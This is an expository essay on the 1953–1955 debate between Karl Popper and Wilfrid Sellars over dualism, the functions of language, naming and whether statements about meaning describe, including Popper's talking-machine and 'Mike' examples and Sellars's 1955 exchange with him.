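# Popper and Sellars on language and the mind, 1953 to 1955

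## Popper's 1953 argument that no physical theory can explain describing and arguing

Karl Popper (1953), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* that no theory confined to physical causes can explain how people describe things and argue about them. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Eleventh International Congress of Philosophy. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1954) objected in *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism*, published in the journal *Analysis*, and Popper (1955) replied there in *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem*. The 1953 paper discusses machines at some length, but the two notes do not debate them. In the notes, both men accept that talk about minds does not translate into talk about behaviour, and they discuss what follows from that, what counts as a fact, and what people are doing when they say what a word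 means.

Popper wrote the paper with *The Sensory Order* in mind, a book that the economist Friedrich Hayek had sent him in 1952. It explains sensory qualities such as colours by the way nerve connections in the brain sort incoming impulses. Edward Feser (2011), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, reconstructed the private dispute that followed, partly from unpublished papers. He quotes a letter of 2 December 1952 in which Popper told Hayek that he could not rule out a causal theory of perception but thought he could rule out a causal theory of human language, and that he had ten days to finish a paper on it. In January Popper praised Hayek's account of the level of mind below language, but added that "there can be no causal or physiological theory of reason". Popper's argument for dualism starts from what people do with words, whereas many others start from the feel of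 pain or the look of red.

### The positions on mind and body

Dualism is the view that mental and physical states differ in kind. Popper defends interactionism, the form of dualism on which the two also act on each other. In a book they wrote together much later, Popper and Eccles illustrated this with the example of a difficult letter. The writer's mind acts on the writer's body and, through a chain of physical events, on the reader's mind. Other dualists reject interactionism. Parallelists hold that mental and physical events occur side by side without affecting each other, and epiphenomenalists hold that physical events produce mental ones but never the reverse.

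Physicalism is the view that everything that happens, speech included, can be explained by physical causes alone. Behaviourists hold that talk of minds is, or can be replaced by, talk of behaviour and of dispositions to behave. Supporters of the two-language theory hold that physics and psychology are two ways of talking about the same facts.

Popper sorts these views with two questions about a station-master who signals to a signalman that a train is leaving. He asks whether the station-master has a belief about the train in addition to behaving as if he had one, and whether the signalman could understand the message perfectly and still, for some reason, behave as if he had misunderstood it. Anyone who answers yes faces the body-mind problem in roughly the form Descartes gave it, while anyone who answers no is a physicalist or a behaviourist. Some philosophers in 1953 would have called the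 questions meaningless, on the ground that observing behaviour is the only way to find out about a belief or a toothache, but Popper thinks they confuse a fact with the evidence for it.

Popper's second reply to the charge of meaninglessness comes from logic. Bertrand Russell once thought the formula "x is an element of x" was inherently meaningless, and built a formal system, the theory of types, that excludes it. Logicians can build other systems in which the formula is well formed. So a critic who finds no place for an expression in one formal language has not shown that no language has a place for it. The critic can say only that he does not see how to construct one that does.

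### Four functions of language

Popper took three functions of language from Karl Bühler, the psychologist under whom he had written his doctoral dissertation, and added a fourth. Bühler first proposed the three in 1918, by Popper's account, and returned to them in his *Theory of Language* of 1934. The English translation of that book, as *The Model of Language as Organon* (2014) quotes it, has the formula "What human language does is threefold: profession, triggering and representation." In Popper's terms the full list runs:

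1. Expressive: an utterance is an outward symptom of the speaker's state.
2. Signalling: it provokes, or may provoke, a reaction in someone else.
3. Descriptive: it states how things are, truly or falsely.
4. Argumentative: it gives reasons for or against a view.

Popper claims that these four functions form a hierarchy, though he does not claim that the list is complete and mentions advising and prescribing as further uses. Each higher function requires all the lower ones, but the lower ones can occur without the higher ones. A yelp expresses pain and may bring help, but it describes nothing. A driver who says "The bridge must be closed, because the barrier is down" performs all four functions at once. Popper kept this ordering in his later writing, including *Materialism and the Autonomous World 3*.

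The hierarchy matters to the argument because nobody argues without describing something, so a physical theory that cannot explain describing cannot explain arguing either.

Intention separates the two higher functions from the two lower ones. On Popper's account, a person describes only if he "speaks intentionally about something". The phrase merges two ideas that philosophers often keep apart, doing something on purpose and aboutness, the property a thought or sentence has of being about something. Popper then asserts that two people's speech may be indistinguishable even though one of them describes and the other only expresses and signals, and that a causal physical theory can cover only the expressing and signalling. This last claim needs support, and the rest of the paper contains five arguments that bear on it.

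### The case against the two-language theory

Popper disposes of the two-language theory in a single paragraph, numbered 1.31, which is also the paragraph that Sellars went on to attack.

1. On the two-language theory, physics and psychology are two ways of talking about the same facts.
2. If two languages deal with the same facts, their statements translate into one another.
3. The statements of psychology and physics do not translate into one another.
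4. So the two languages deal with different kinds of facts, and the theory is false.

Popper adds that the body-mind problem is how these two kinds of facts are related, and that stating it requires a single language that can describe both.

Few of Popper's readers would have defended translatability by 1953, and Sellars gives it up too. The argument therefore depends on its second premise. That premise was reasonable for neutral monism, the earlier view from which the theory developed, because neutral monists held that physics and psychology both abbreviate statements about some neutral "given" material. If that were so, one could expand a psychological statement into the neutral vocabulary and shorten it again into a physical one. Without the neutral material, nothing guarantees that such a translation exists. When a cook calls the oven hot and a physicist gives the average energy of the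 air molecules inside it, their statements are not translations of each other, since the cook may never have heard of molecules. It is still reasonable to think that they report the same state of the oven. A physicalist can say the same about a toothache and a condition of the nerves. Popper's paragraph therefore counts against one historical theory, but not against other views on which mental and physical words refer to the same thing. Sellars challenged the premise in a different way, through the word "fact".

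The wording of Popper's paper differs between the 1953 text and the later reprint in his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, but the argument is the same. The transcription now online follows the reprint, in which mutual translatability "had to be given up long ago" and the languages are "not inter-translatable". Sellars quotes the 1953 text, which has "long since" and "not translatable".

### Thermometers, talking machines and forged banknotes

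A wall thermometer expresses its internal state and signals. Popper argues that people hold its maker responsible for any description it gives of the room's temperature, even if it records the temperature in writing, because the thermometer is an instrument for describing, like a pen.

He then makes the machine more complicated. It has a lens, an analyser and a speaking apparatus, and when an object of medium size comes before the lens it pronounces "cat" or "dog", or sometimes "I don't know". Its builders can make it wait for a question, or have it complain now and then that it is getting tired, or vary its answers by built-in probabilities. Someone who did not know how it worked might think that it was describing, as a person who had never heard of radio might think that the set on the table was arguing. The reasoning, laid out in steps, is this:

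1. To describe or argue, a speaker must speak intentionally about something.
2. A thermometer has no such intentions, so it only expresses and signals.
3. Once people completely understand how a machine works, how to copy it and who designed it, they see that it differs from the thermometer only in complexity.
4. No degree of complexity turns a thing without intentions into a thing with them.
5. So no physical machine describes or argues.

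Popper's argument applies to humans as well as machines. A man conditioned to make the sound "cat" when he sees cats, with no intention of naming anything, is not describing them either.

The third step assumes that understanding how a thing works shows that it has no intentions. Suppose physiologists one day understood Peter's brain as thoroughly as an engineer understands a thermometer, including how to copy it. By the same reasoning, Peter would have no intentions, and nobody would ever have described anything. Popper makes two claims elsewhere in the paper that would let him avoid this conclusion. He holds that determinism is a misinterpretation even of classical physics (paragraph 1.4), and that minds can start physical events that have no sufficient physical cause. If so, no purely physical account of Peter's brain could be complete in the way that an account of a thermometer is.

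Indeterminism alone is not enough, though. Popper allows the talking machine its built-in probabilities and still classes it with the thermometer, so a merely unpredictable brain would belong in the same class. He needs something non-physical to act where physical causes leave the outcome open. That is interactionism, the view he sets out to restate in the paper, and he gives a reader who doubts it no independent reason to accept the third step.

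The remark about design suggests another defence, which is that the thermometer's readings are its maker's descriptions, whereas nobody made Peter. On this defence, whether something can describe depends on its origin and not on how it works. A perfect copy of Peter built in a workshop would then describe nothing, even though it worked in exactly the same way as Peter, who does describe things.

Popper's banknote example suggests that he may be willing to accept a result of this kind. He uses it to answer the objection that two things do not differ if no observation can tell them apart. He imagines two pound notes that are physically indistinguishable, even in their serial number. At least one is presumably a forgery, and it does not become genuine because the forger did perfect work or because every trace of the forgery has vanished. This is a good answer to a positivist who identifies a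 fact with the evidence for it, but a much weaker one to a physicalist. A note is genuine because of where it came from, and the printing and issuing of banknotes are past physical events. Two objects can match perfectly now and still differ in their causal history, and a physicalist can say that describing depends on history in the same way.

In paragraph 4.21 Popper grants that machines could be built "to any behaviouristic specification", but denies that they would describe. A machine's performance alone therefore cannot refute him, even if it talks exactly as people do on any subject. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed judging machines by whether their written answers pass for a person's, and Popper was still criticising that test in 1993.

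The concession has an awkward consequence for Popper's treatment of other minds. He says that people who argue cannot help attributing intentions to each other, and that they are sometimes mistaken. Someone who met the perfect machine without knowing how it worked would argue with it in good faith, and would have exactly the same grounds for doing so as for arguing with his neighbours.

### The machine that says "Mike"

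Popper regards the machine argument as the weaker one. "But there are stronger reasons", he writes, and turns to naming, the simplest case of describing. He describes a machine that says "Mike" whenever it detects a ginger cat. The machine seems to be a working causal model of the relation between a name and the thing it names (the "name-relation"), because the cat sets off a chain of events that leads to the name.

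1. A causal theory of naming must treat the name-relation as a causal chain that runs from the thing to its name.
2. Physically, the chain does not start with the cat, since the machine had to be in a state of readiness beforehand. It does not stop with the word either, since further states follow.
3. Only somebody's interpretation makes the cat and the word the two ends of the chain.
4. So the name-relation is not a causal relation, and no causal model can realise it.
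5. Naming is the simplest descriptive use of words, so no causal physical theory of describing or arguing is possible.

Popper notes that even the word has no physical boundary, since one could take the whole reaction as the name, or only its last part, "Ike". He adds that all of this also holds for a human being's response, if one considers it purely as a causal process. The argument is therefore more general than the one about thermometers, because it does not depend on the speaker being a machine.

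Feser (2008), in *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V*, restated the argument with a longer causal chain. Someone flips a switch, current reaches a lamp, light bounces off a cat on a mat and into an observer's eye, neurons fire, and the observer goes to the refrigerator for milk, drops the bottle and cuts an ankle. Feser asks why the cat should count as the beginning rather than the switch or a photon halfway to the retina, and why one particular brain event should count as the end rather than the next one. He accepts that the causes and effects are real whatever anyone thinks, but says the choice of end points depends on somebody's interests. People care about cats, for example, and seldom about single photons. Feser observes that Hilary Putnam later reached a similar argument, apparently without knowing Popper's.

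The step from the third line to the fourth assumes that interpreting is not itself a causal process. If it is one, happening in the brain of whoever watches the machine, then physical causes do single out the cat and the word, by way of the watcher. Feser replies that this is circular, because the watcher's interpretation has to be about the cat and the word, and aboutness is what had to be explained.

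That answer is strong against anyone who relies on an unexplained interpreter, but weaker against someone who can identify the end points of the causal chain without one. If the lamp, distance and angle vary, the machine still says "Mike" as long as a ginger cat is present, and it stops when the cat is removed. The cat is common to all these causal chains, and that is a fact about how the machine is built, regardless of what its onlookers care about. Jerry Fodor's theory of meaning, which Feser mentions and rejects, uses patterns of dependence of roughly this kind.

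Part of Popper's argument still stands. The machine responds to ginger cats in general, so it also says "Mike" when shown the neighbour's ginger cat. A person who called that cat "Mike" would be making a mistake, but nothing in the pattern of causes makes the machine's response a mistake. Popper comes near this point when he writes that naming involves some kind of knowledge that "Mike" is by convention the name of this cat, and some kind of intention to use it that way. It is a pity that he does not develop the point, because an account of error is harder to supply than a pair of end points.

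Hayek tried to meet the challenge in a draft, "Within Systems and About Systems", published in *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology* (2017), a volume of his collected works. He imagined two systems of the same design that classify their surroundings and communicate. He could easily account for expression, since a system that can learn to predict events around it can learn to predict another system from its outward signs. He could also account for signalling, since a machine that looks for fuel when its own stock runs low can do the same when another machine sends it the reading. The draft breaks off in the middle of the descriptive function and never reaches arguing. Feser thinks that it was going wrong anyway, because Hayek used words such as "representation" and "map", which already presuppose aboutness. Feser concludes that nobody has yet answered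 Popper. The unfinished draft is poor evidence for such a broad claim, since authors abandon drafts for many reasons, but the complaint about vocabulary is fair.

### Acting on a contradiction

Section 6 of the paper moves from what physical theories cannot explain to what minds do. When someone says "Here is Mike", Mike's presence may be one of the physical causes. Popper compares this with a person who realises that an opponent's argument is contradictory and therefore says so.

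1. A person's grasp of a contradiction can lead him to act, for instance by speaking.
2. A contradiction is a logical relation, and logical relations do not belong to the physical world.
3. So no physical object stands to his remark as Mike stands to "Here is Mike". He need not even see or hear the opponent's words to realise that the theory is contradictory.
4. So his action starts a physical chain that has no sufficient physical cause.
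5. So mental states act on physical ones.

Popper thinks only a mistaken belief in determinism stands in the way of this conclusion. He says the old objection that mind and body are too unlike to affect each other rested on an outdated theory of causation. He calls people who act in this way "first movers".

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth lines. Even if no outside object plays the part of the cat, something physical may still cause the remark. A physicalist will say that the person's memory of the theory, and the process of comparing its parts, are states of his brain. An adding machine can ring a bell when two totals disagree. Disagreement between numbers is as abstract as contradiction, yet ordinary levers ring the bell, because an engineer arranged them to move in step with the arithmetic. Popper would presumably reply that the levers stand for numbers only under somebody's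 interpretation. But that reply repeats the argument about "Mike", so the present argument would be no stronger than that earlier one.

### The charge that physicalism defeats itself

Popper's shortest argument is a parenthetical remark in paragraph 3.6. He aims it at every philosophy that treats the physical world as causally complete, including epiphenomenalism and parallelism, which are forms of dualism.

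1. These philosophies are of interest only for the arguments in their favour.
2. If any of them is true, there is nothing to language beyond expressing and signalling.
3. Then there are no arguments.
4. So their supporters argue, without meaning to, that arguments do not exist.

A physicalist will reject the second premise, because he believes that people argue and that physical causes explain how they do it. Popper anticipates this reply and says that such a person must either ignore the difference between the higher and lower functions or hold that the higher ones are "nothing but" special cases of the lower. The second option is less damaging than it sounds, since whales are nothing but a special case of mammals and they still exist. To conclude from "nothing but" that the higher functions do not exist, Popper must already have shown that expressing and signalling, however elaborate, never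 amount to arguing, and for that he depends on his examples of the machines and "Mike".

Feser (2011) connects Popper's view of arguing with what other philosophers call the argument from reason. In its usual form, the argument is that if physical causes alone produce a belief, including a belief in physicalism, the believer does not hold it because of the reasons for it and so has no ground for trusting it. That version at least gives a physicalist something to explain, which is how the same belief can have both a cause in the brain and a reason in its favour. A physicalist who could not explain this would lose the right to argue for physicalism, though that failure would not make physicalism false.

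## Sellars's 1954 objection that saying what words mean is not describing

Sellars's note does not address most of Popper's arguments, including those about the thermometer and the banknotes and the charge that physicalism defeats itself. He quotes paragraph 1.31, in which Popper rejects the two-language theory, and makes one objection to that paragraph and another to the later sections on the name-relation. He agrees that the 1930s version of the theory is untenable and that talk about minds does not translate into talk about behaviour, "in spite of Ryle's valiant efforts to the contrary". (Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had analysed much of our talk about minds as talk about dispositions to behave.) He denies only that the two-language theory must fail because such translations do.

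### What counts as a fact

Popper had written that if two languages cannot be translated into each other, they deal with different kinds of facts. Sellars replies that "fact" is a tricky word. When Jones says that we ought to fulfil our undertakings, Smith answers, "That's a fact", but might equally well have answered, "That's true". In this broad sense, there is a fact for every true statement, including moral statements. The fact that we ought to fulfil our undertakings then belongs to a different set from the fact that the moon is round. But Sellars doubts that Popper would conclude that these are both sets of descriptive facts.

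If Popper means "fact" in the broad sense, his premise is safe but doesn't help him, because saying that two languages deal with different facts may then be only another way of saying that one can't be translated into the other. If he means descriptive facts, the premise has some force, but he must also assume that people use both languages to describe. Translation might fail simply because people use one of the languages for something else.

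When Sellars quotes the premise a second time, he writes "different sets of facts" where Popper wrote "different kinds". The slip makes Popper's claim sound milder, but Sellars's objection does not depend on it, because "fact" is equally ambiguous in both versions.

So far Sellars has found a missing assumption, and the assumption looks true. "Peter has a toothache" seems to describe Peter as plainly as "Peter has a cavity" does. For his objection to work, Sellars needs some part of our talk about minds that does not describe, and he finds it in aboutness. This limits what the note can achieve, because a toothache is not about anything. A dualist persuaded by the feel of pain could accept everything in the note. Sellars did consider sensations elsewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with an early recognition of the "hard problem" of sensory consciousness,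 the problem of why physical processes in the brain come with any felt quality. In this note he was answering Popper, who had rested his case on language.

### "E is about x" and "we ought"

Sellars calls Popper's treatment of naming "telling, if uneven", and accepts what he takes to be its result. Let E be any linguistic expression. Then nobody can define "E is about x" in causal or physical terms. (Popper would deny in his reply that he had been arguing about definitions at all.) On Sellars's reading, Popper gets from there to dualism as follows:

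1. "E is about x" cannot be defined in causal or physical terms.
2. "E is about x" is a descriptive statement, with the same sort of role as "The moon is round".
3. So there are descriptive facts about aboutness, over and above all the facts that do not involve it.
4. So dualism is true.

Sellars says that Popper adds the second line without stating it, and that it is false. When people say that an expression is about something, means something or names something, they are conveying to a hearer how people use that expression, not describing. They do this by using an equivalent expression themselves. In Sellars's words, "Semantical-talk is no more describing-talk than is obligation-talk."

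The comparison with obligation shows how a word can be indefinable without standing for anything extra. Suppose someone lists everything that happened when Jones borrowed ten pounds, including what he said, what the lender expected and how people in their town treat those who default. The list does not contain the statement that Jones ought to repay the money, and no rewording will produce it. Sellars thinks this is because "ought" is used to do something other than describe, such as guide or demand action, and not because the list omits a special moral ingredient of the situation. He takes the same view of "means".

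The comparison will do little to persuade a reader who prefers the first view of "ought". G. E. Moore, for instance, had held that goodness is a real property of things which no natural science can detect, and a follower of Moore could say that aboutness is another such property. Sellars does not argue against this position in the note, but relies on Popper's not holding it.

Sellars also concedes more than he has to when he writes that if the second line were true, "Dualism would be the answer." Two descriptions can report the same state of affairs even if neither can be translated into the other, as with the cook and the physicist at the oven. A physicalist who thinks that "E is about x" does describe something can say the same about it. Such a physicalist would have to explain which state of affairs it describes, while Sellars's own solution avoids the need for that explanation.

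### How "es regnet" gets its meaning explained

The note only summarises this doctrine, and in a footnote Sellars refers to two earlier papers for the rest. The fuller one, "A Semantical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem", appeared in the journal *Methodos* in 1953. Its central example is the semantical statement "'es regnet' means it is raining". The paper is thirty-eight pages long, according to *Wilfrid Sellars. Mind, meaning, and behavior* (1957), the Association for Symbolic Logic's joint review of the papers in the exchange.

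An English speaker might say this to a friend who knows no German. She mentions the German words, which is why they are in quotation marks. She offers "it is raining" as a sample, without mentioning it as she does the German words or using it to report the weather. Her friend already knows how to use that sentence, including when to say it, what follows from it, and what would show it to be false. He now knows that he can use "es regnet" in the same way.

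Two other statements resemble this one but differ from it. "Germans tend to say 'es regnet' when they see rain" describes a habit that an observer could confirm. It does not give the meaning, since people also talk about rain they cannot see, and Germans may tend to say "I forgot my umbrella" in the same circumstances. "'Es regnet' has the same use as 'it is raining'" only mentions the two sentences. A Japanese speaker who knew neither language could learn from a translation of that statement that the two sentences match without learning what either means. The semantical statement informs the hearer only because he can already use the English sentence in it.

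This lets Sellars explain why the definitions fail. A causal description of German habits, however full, contains no sample for the hearer to follow, so it cannot replace the semantical statement. The failure comes from how semantical statements work, and explaining it does not require a non-physical relation between the German words and the rain.

The weak point in Sellars's objection is the claim that semantical statements do not describe at all. If someone tells a traveller that "es regnet" means it is snowing, she has misinformed him, and it seems natural to add that she has misinformed him about how Germans talk. Sellars can answer that her statement conveys information about usage without stating it, much as a person who says "It is raining" conveys that she believes so but describes only the weather. The parallel is imperfect because the remark about the weather states something besides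 what it conveys, and it is hard to find anything that the statement about "es regnet" states besides what it conveys about usage.

Perhaps semantical statements describe by using samples. A shopper who holds up a scrap of cloth and says "The curtains are this colour" is describing the curtains, although no statement about wavelengths translates what he said. If "means" works like that, Sellars was wrong to deny that it describes. Popper would gain little, though, because the statement would describe how Germans use a sentence. He would still have to show that using a sentence requires something physical causes can't supply.

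That depends partly on whether "use" refers to what people do with an expression or to what they are supposed to do with it. Popper's machine makes a mistake when it says "Mike" to the neighbour's ginger cat only if use includes a rule. The comparison with "ought" fits this second sense well. Saying what "Mike" means would be partly saying how one ought to use it, which would explain why errors are possible and why no description of behaviour is equivalent to a statement of meaning. A physicalist who takes this line must explain how creatures governed by physical causes come to follow rules rather than just have regular habits.

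### Logical and causal reducibility

In the 1953 paper, Sellars distinguishes two senses in which one vocabulary can be reducible to another. It is logically reducible if its terms can be defined in the other's, as "bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried man". It is causally reducible if everything reported in it can be causally explained in the other, whether or not such definitions exist.

"Ought" again shows how the second could hold without the first. Suppose an anthropologist wants to explain why the people of a village return borrowed tools and scold those who do not. She describes how they bring up their children, what happens to people who lose their neighbours' goodwill, and how the custom began. She reports that the villagers use a word like "ought", but she never has to say herself that they ought to return the tools. If her explanation succeeds, she has explained the whole practice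 of talking about obligation without using the language of obligation. She has still not defined "ought", and a villager could not learn from her explanation whether he ought to return a borrowed tool.

Sellars thinks that talk about meaning could be causally reducible to a science of behaviour without being logically reducible to it. Scientists might explain what causes every utterance of "es regnet" and every utterance of "'es regnet' means it is raining". Their explanation would mention semantical statements as things people say, but would not need to contain any. This is possible if the irreducible words do something other than describe, because they then add no events for the explanation to cover.

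Sellars finds the causal thesis reasonable but does not argue for it. This matters because Popper had denied causal reducibility in 1953. Sellars's note shows at most that the failure of logical reducibility is no reason to deny causal reducibility. Popper had offered other reasons, including the example of a person who speaks up because he has noticed a contradiction, and Sellars's distinction does not answer them.

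### Thoughts as states of the body

To cover thoughts as well, Sellars extends this account from words to states inside the speaker. He proposes that a mind's having a thought about O is identical to a body's having a state S, where S means O.

Suppose Jones looks out of the window and silently thinks that it is raining. On this proposal, his body is in some state S, and S means it is raining. The first half of that statement describes Jones, and a physiologist might one day describe S in more detail. The second half works like the statement about "es regnet". It conveys how S functions in Jones by giving a sentence that functions similarly in us. S tends to arise when he sees rain, leads to other states such as the thought that the streets will be wet, and may send him to look for his umbrella. No separate mental event accompanies S. Yet "Jones is thinking about the rain" does not translate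 into a physiological report, because such a report contains nothing that corresponds to "means".

The Stanford Encyclopedia article says that Sellars can claim the first explicit functionalist treatment of states that have aboutness. Functionalists identify a mental state by its usual causes, its effects and its connections with other states, not by what it is made of. Many later functionalists hoped to define mental terms by these causal roles, but Sellars did not, because he agreed with Popper that aboutness cannot be defined in causal terms.

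The proposal takes the meaning of sentences as the model for how thoughts are about things. Roderick Chisholm later objected that sentences are about things only because people use them to express thoughts.

### The computing machine and the aeroplane

The identity does not require the body to be human. In paragraphs 51 and 52, Sellars imagines an objector who points out that, on such a theory, a computing machine could have "thoughts" about an aeroplane. Sellars does not dispute this. He sets aside the question of whether machines can think. He grants that no machine is, or will be, conscious in the way that humans are, but he denies that this sort of consciousness is what makes a state mental.

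Sellars does not assert that machines think, and he offers the objector a rather sweeping concession about machines' future without giving grounds for it. But he rejects the inference from "not conscious as we are" to "without mental states". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* presents him as often in dialogue with Descartes. Here he departs from the Cartesian tradition, which makes consciousness the mark of the mental, by holding that the mark of a thought is that it means something.

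Popper had classed all machines, however complicated, with the thermometer. Sellars's theory has no such general rule, because whether a machine's state means an aeroplane would depend on how closely the state's role resembles that of the word "aeroplane" in our speech. We use the word to ask questions, draw conclusions and talk about aircraft that are not there, so a state that only turns a pointer toward the aircraft would resemble it very little. A state that played more of these roles would have a better claim to mean an aeroplane, and the theory sets no limit in advance on how good that claim could become. Neither man raised the subject in the *Analysis* notes, so they never argued this difference out.

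### Does "believes" describe?

In paragraph 20 of the 1953 paper, Sellars treats "believes" as a descriptive term. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, which holds that statements of aboutness do not describe. A belief involves aboutness because to believe is to believe something, for example that it is raining.

The difficulty also affects Sellars's account of "ought". The anthropologist did not have to say that the villagers ought to return the tools, but she would find it hard to avoid saying that they believe they ought to. She can use belief reports in a causal explanation if they describe, but if they are partly semantical, her explanation uses some of the vocabulary that Sellars wanted to explain.

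One way out, suggested by the identity, is to treat "Jones believes that it is raining" as a mixed statement, which describes Jones as being in a certain state and also conveys, by means of a sample, what that state means. "Believes" would then count as descriptive because of the first part. But Jones's belief that it is raining and his belief that it is Tuesday are presumably different states of his body, and at present we can specify which one we mean only by saying what he believes. Without the semantical part, the statement describes Jones only as being in some state or other, which does not explain why he picked up an umbrella.

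Sellars could reply that the explanation depends on the state's causal role, and that "that it is raining" is a convenient way to indicate a role which a finished science would describe in full. The two claims would then be consistent, because "believes" is descriptive to the extent that there is a causal role for it to pick out, but non-descriptive in that we use a sentence of our own to pick it out. But this reply makes the solution depend on the causal thesis, because the anthropologist may use belief reports as stand-ins only if science could eventually replace them with descriptions of causal roles. Popper had argued that science never could, and Sellars had said only that the opposite view was reasonable.

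## Popper's 1955 reply and the disagreement it left standing

Popper's reply has three parts and runs to five pages of *Analysis*, while Sellars's note runs to two. Sellars had called the 1953 paper "telling, if uneven", and Popper answers that he feels its unevenness more keenly than the princess in Andersen's story felt the pea. But he thinks Sellars has found only two "largish lumps of stuffing", which are easy to smooth out. He says the problems that keep him awake, the small hard peas, are elsewhere in the paper, but he never says where.

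### Who held that both languages describe

Sellars had said that two languages that cannot be translated into each other deal with different descriptive facts only if people use both of them to describe. Popper fully agrees but says, "I completely fail to see its relevance." His paragraph was a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that derives an absurdity from an opponent's view. The two-language theorists hold that physics and psychology are two ways of talking about the same facts. This view already implies that both languages describe, so these theorists are committed to the premise that Sellars found missing. Popper says he added only that languages that cannot be translated into each other cannot be about the same facts. He also says that he uses "facts" in whatever sense the theorists did, so he cannot be accused of sliding from a narrow sense to a broad one. Moral facts, which he calls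 "quasi facts", are not part of the argument.

Popper is right about whose premise it was, but a reductio refutes only people who accept all of its steps. Using "facts" in the same sense throughout prevents an equivocation, but it doesn't make Popper's own step true. Neutral monists had a reason to accept that step, but the example of the cook and the physicist at the oven shows why others need not.

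Sellars's own theory avoids Popper's argument at an earlier step, because on that theory not all talk about minds is descriptive. If talk of meaning is not descriptive, it makes no sense to ask whether the semantical part of "Jones is thinking about the rain" describes the same facts as a physiologist's report. Popper could fairly say that this is not the theory he attacked, and Sellars had already agreed that the 1930s version was untenable. To that extent they are arguing over whether a new theory deserves an old name. The dispute still matters for dualism, because if a theory like Sellars's is available, refuting the old theory does not leave dualism as the only alternative.

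### "Defined" and "realization"

Popper begins the second part of the reply by denying that he ever defended the thesis that nobody can define aboutness in the language of behaviour. Sellars had credited him with a good defence of it. Popper thinks it is nearly always irrelevant whether one can define a term in somebody's language, since people may legitimately use a term without defining it. The exception is when the opponent's own claim was about definitions. Popper reread his paper, found no trace of the thesis, and publicly recanted anything he might ever have based on it. Although he believes the thesis is true, he recanted because he "should hate the idea" of philosophizing with such arguments.

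Section 5 of the 1953 paper supports Popper on this point. His thesis there is that "a causal realization of the name-relation cannot exist", and realization concerns what things can be or do, not how words are defined. Coins and notes are money because in the right circumstances they do what money does, even though nobody can define "money" in terms of metal and paper. Popper is denying that any physical process could be naming in the way that a coin is money.

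One phrase shows how the change came about. Popper had written of a "causal physicalistic theory" of linguistic behaviour, and Sellars wrote of defining the name-relation in "causal-physicalistic" terms. Popper complains about the added hyphen and warns that seven other phrases Sellars put in quotation marks are not quotations from his own paper. Replacing "theory" with "terms" did more harm than the hyphen, because it turned a matter of explaining events into one of defining words.

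Still, Sellars's mistake is understandable. Popper had also written in 1953 that "the name-relation is not a causal relation", and if that is so, no correct definition could present it as one. The thesis that Sellars reports therefore follows from this statement, and Popper admits that his arguments might support it, but it is weaker than Popper's own claim. Popper agrees ("Exactly") with Sellars, who showed that the weaker claim does not lead to dualism.

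Popper's low opinion of arguments from definability is a problem for his first answer. In paragraph 1.31 he had inferred from a failure of translation that physics and psychology deal with different kinds of facts. But if the terms of psychology were all definable in physics, its statements would translate, so a failure of translation is a failure of definability. The exception he allows lets him use the argument against neutral monists, who did claim that the statements were translatable, but against no one else. By his 1955 standard, then, he had shown only that their theory was false, yet in 1953 he had gone straight on to say that the relation between the two kinds of facts "constitutes our problem", as if he had shown that there were two kinds.

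### The lecture about probability

Sellars had also accused Popper of tacitly assuming that "E is about x" is a descriptive statement. Popper cannot find this assumption in his paper, but recants it too in case it is there. He agrees that such statements usually do not describe in the way that "The moon is round" does. But he says that "It was a lecture about probability" does describe when someone gives it as the answer to what his last lecture was about. In a footnote, Popper points out that he has just given another example himself by saying what his 1953 arguments were about.

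This exception is more important than Popper makes it seem. The answer tells the questioner something about an event last week, rather than teaching him how to use an expression, and it is false if the lecture was about geometry. Sellars had conceded more than he needed to by granting that dualism would follow if statements of aboutness were descriptive. Both men accepted that aboutness is undefinable, and in Popper's example a statement of aboutness seems to be descriptive. Popper could therefore have claimed victory on Sellars's own terms, but only by using an argument about definability, which he had just said he would not do.

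Sellars could reply that the answer is a mixed statement. It describes the lecturer as having spoken at a certain time, and it conveys how his words function by relating them to the hearer's own talk of probability. This reply is less convincing than Sellars's account of "es regnet", because the lecturer mentions no words whose use the hearer might learn. A colleague could understand the answer without knowing a single sentence of the lecture, or even its language.

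Popper says he has "no objection whatever" to Sellars's account of what people ordinarily do when they say what an expression is about. He does not deny that the account is relevant to his own thesis, but he does not discuss how. Sellars's account threatens Popper's argument about the machine that says "Mike". Popper had argued that no physical process could be the relation between a name and its bearer. But if a person who says "'Mike' is the name of that cat" is conveying how to use a word rather than reporting a relation, there may be no such relation, and a physicalist can accept that no machine realizes it. Popper could have replied that using a name, as opposed to talking about one, still takes knowledge and an intention that no machine has. He had said as much in 1953, but he does not return to the point in 1955.

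### Ryle and the missing division

Popper devotes the third part of his reply to Gilbert Ryle, whom Sellars had mentioned only in passing. He objects that Ryle never held the two-language theory, because Ryle believed that the body-mind problem arises from mistakes within a single natural language. Popper is right about Ryle, and the 1953 paper had treated the two positions separately. But Sellars had not quite attributed the theory to Ryle. Popper's paragraph was about physics and psychology, and Sellars changed the subject to mind talk and behaviour talk. A philosopher can try to analyse mind talk as behaviour talk without holding that physics and psychology are two languages for the same facts.

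Ryle called such mistakes category mistakes. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he imagines a child who watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division will come. The child takes the division to be one more unit of the same sort. Ryle thought dualists make a similar mistake when they take a mind to be something in addition to the ways a person acts and is disposed to act. Popper had argued in 1953 that the idea of a category mistake came from Russell's abandoned belief that certain formulas are inherently meaningless. In 1955 he added arguments from ordinary English.

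Suppose first that English does put words for mental states and words for physical states in different categories. Popper would take this as a hint that the words name different kinds of entities, which is the opposite of Ryle's conclusion. He insists that it would be only a hint, and even calling it a hint may be too strong. The phrases "the average taxpayer" and "the taxpayer next door" behave very differently in English, but they don't name two kinds of person.

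Popper doubts that English separates the two groups of words so neatly. "Thinking of sheep always helps me to fall asleep" has the same form as "Taking bromide always helps me to fall asleep" (bromide was a common sedative). A sentence about reading Mr Smith's novels has the same form too, and Popper notes that "reading" there means more than training one's eyes on the page. These are good examples against Ryle, who thought that joining expressions from different categories with "and" tends to produce a joke, as in "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair." It is not funny to say that thinking of sheep and taking bromide both help one to fall asleep.

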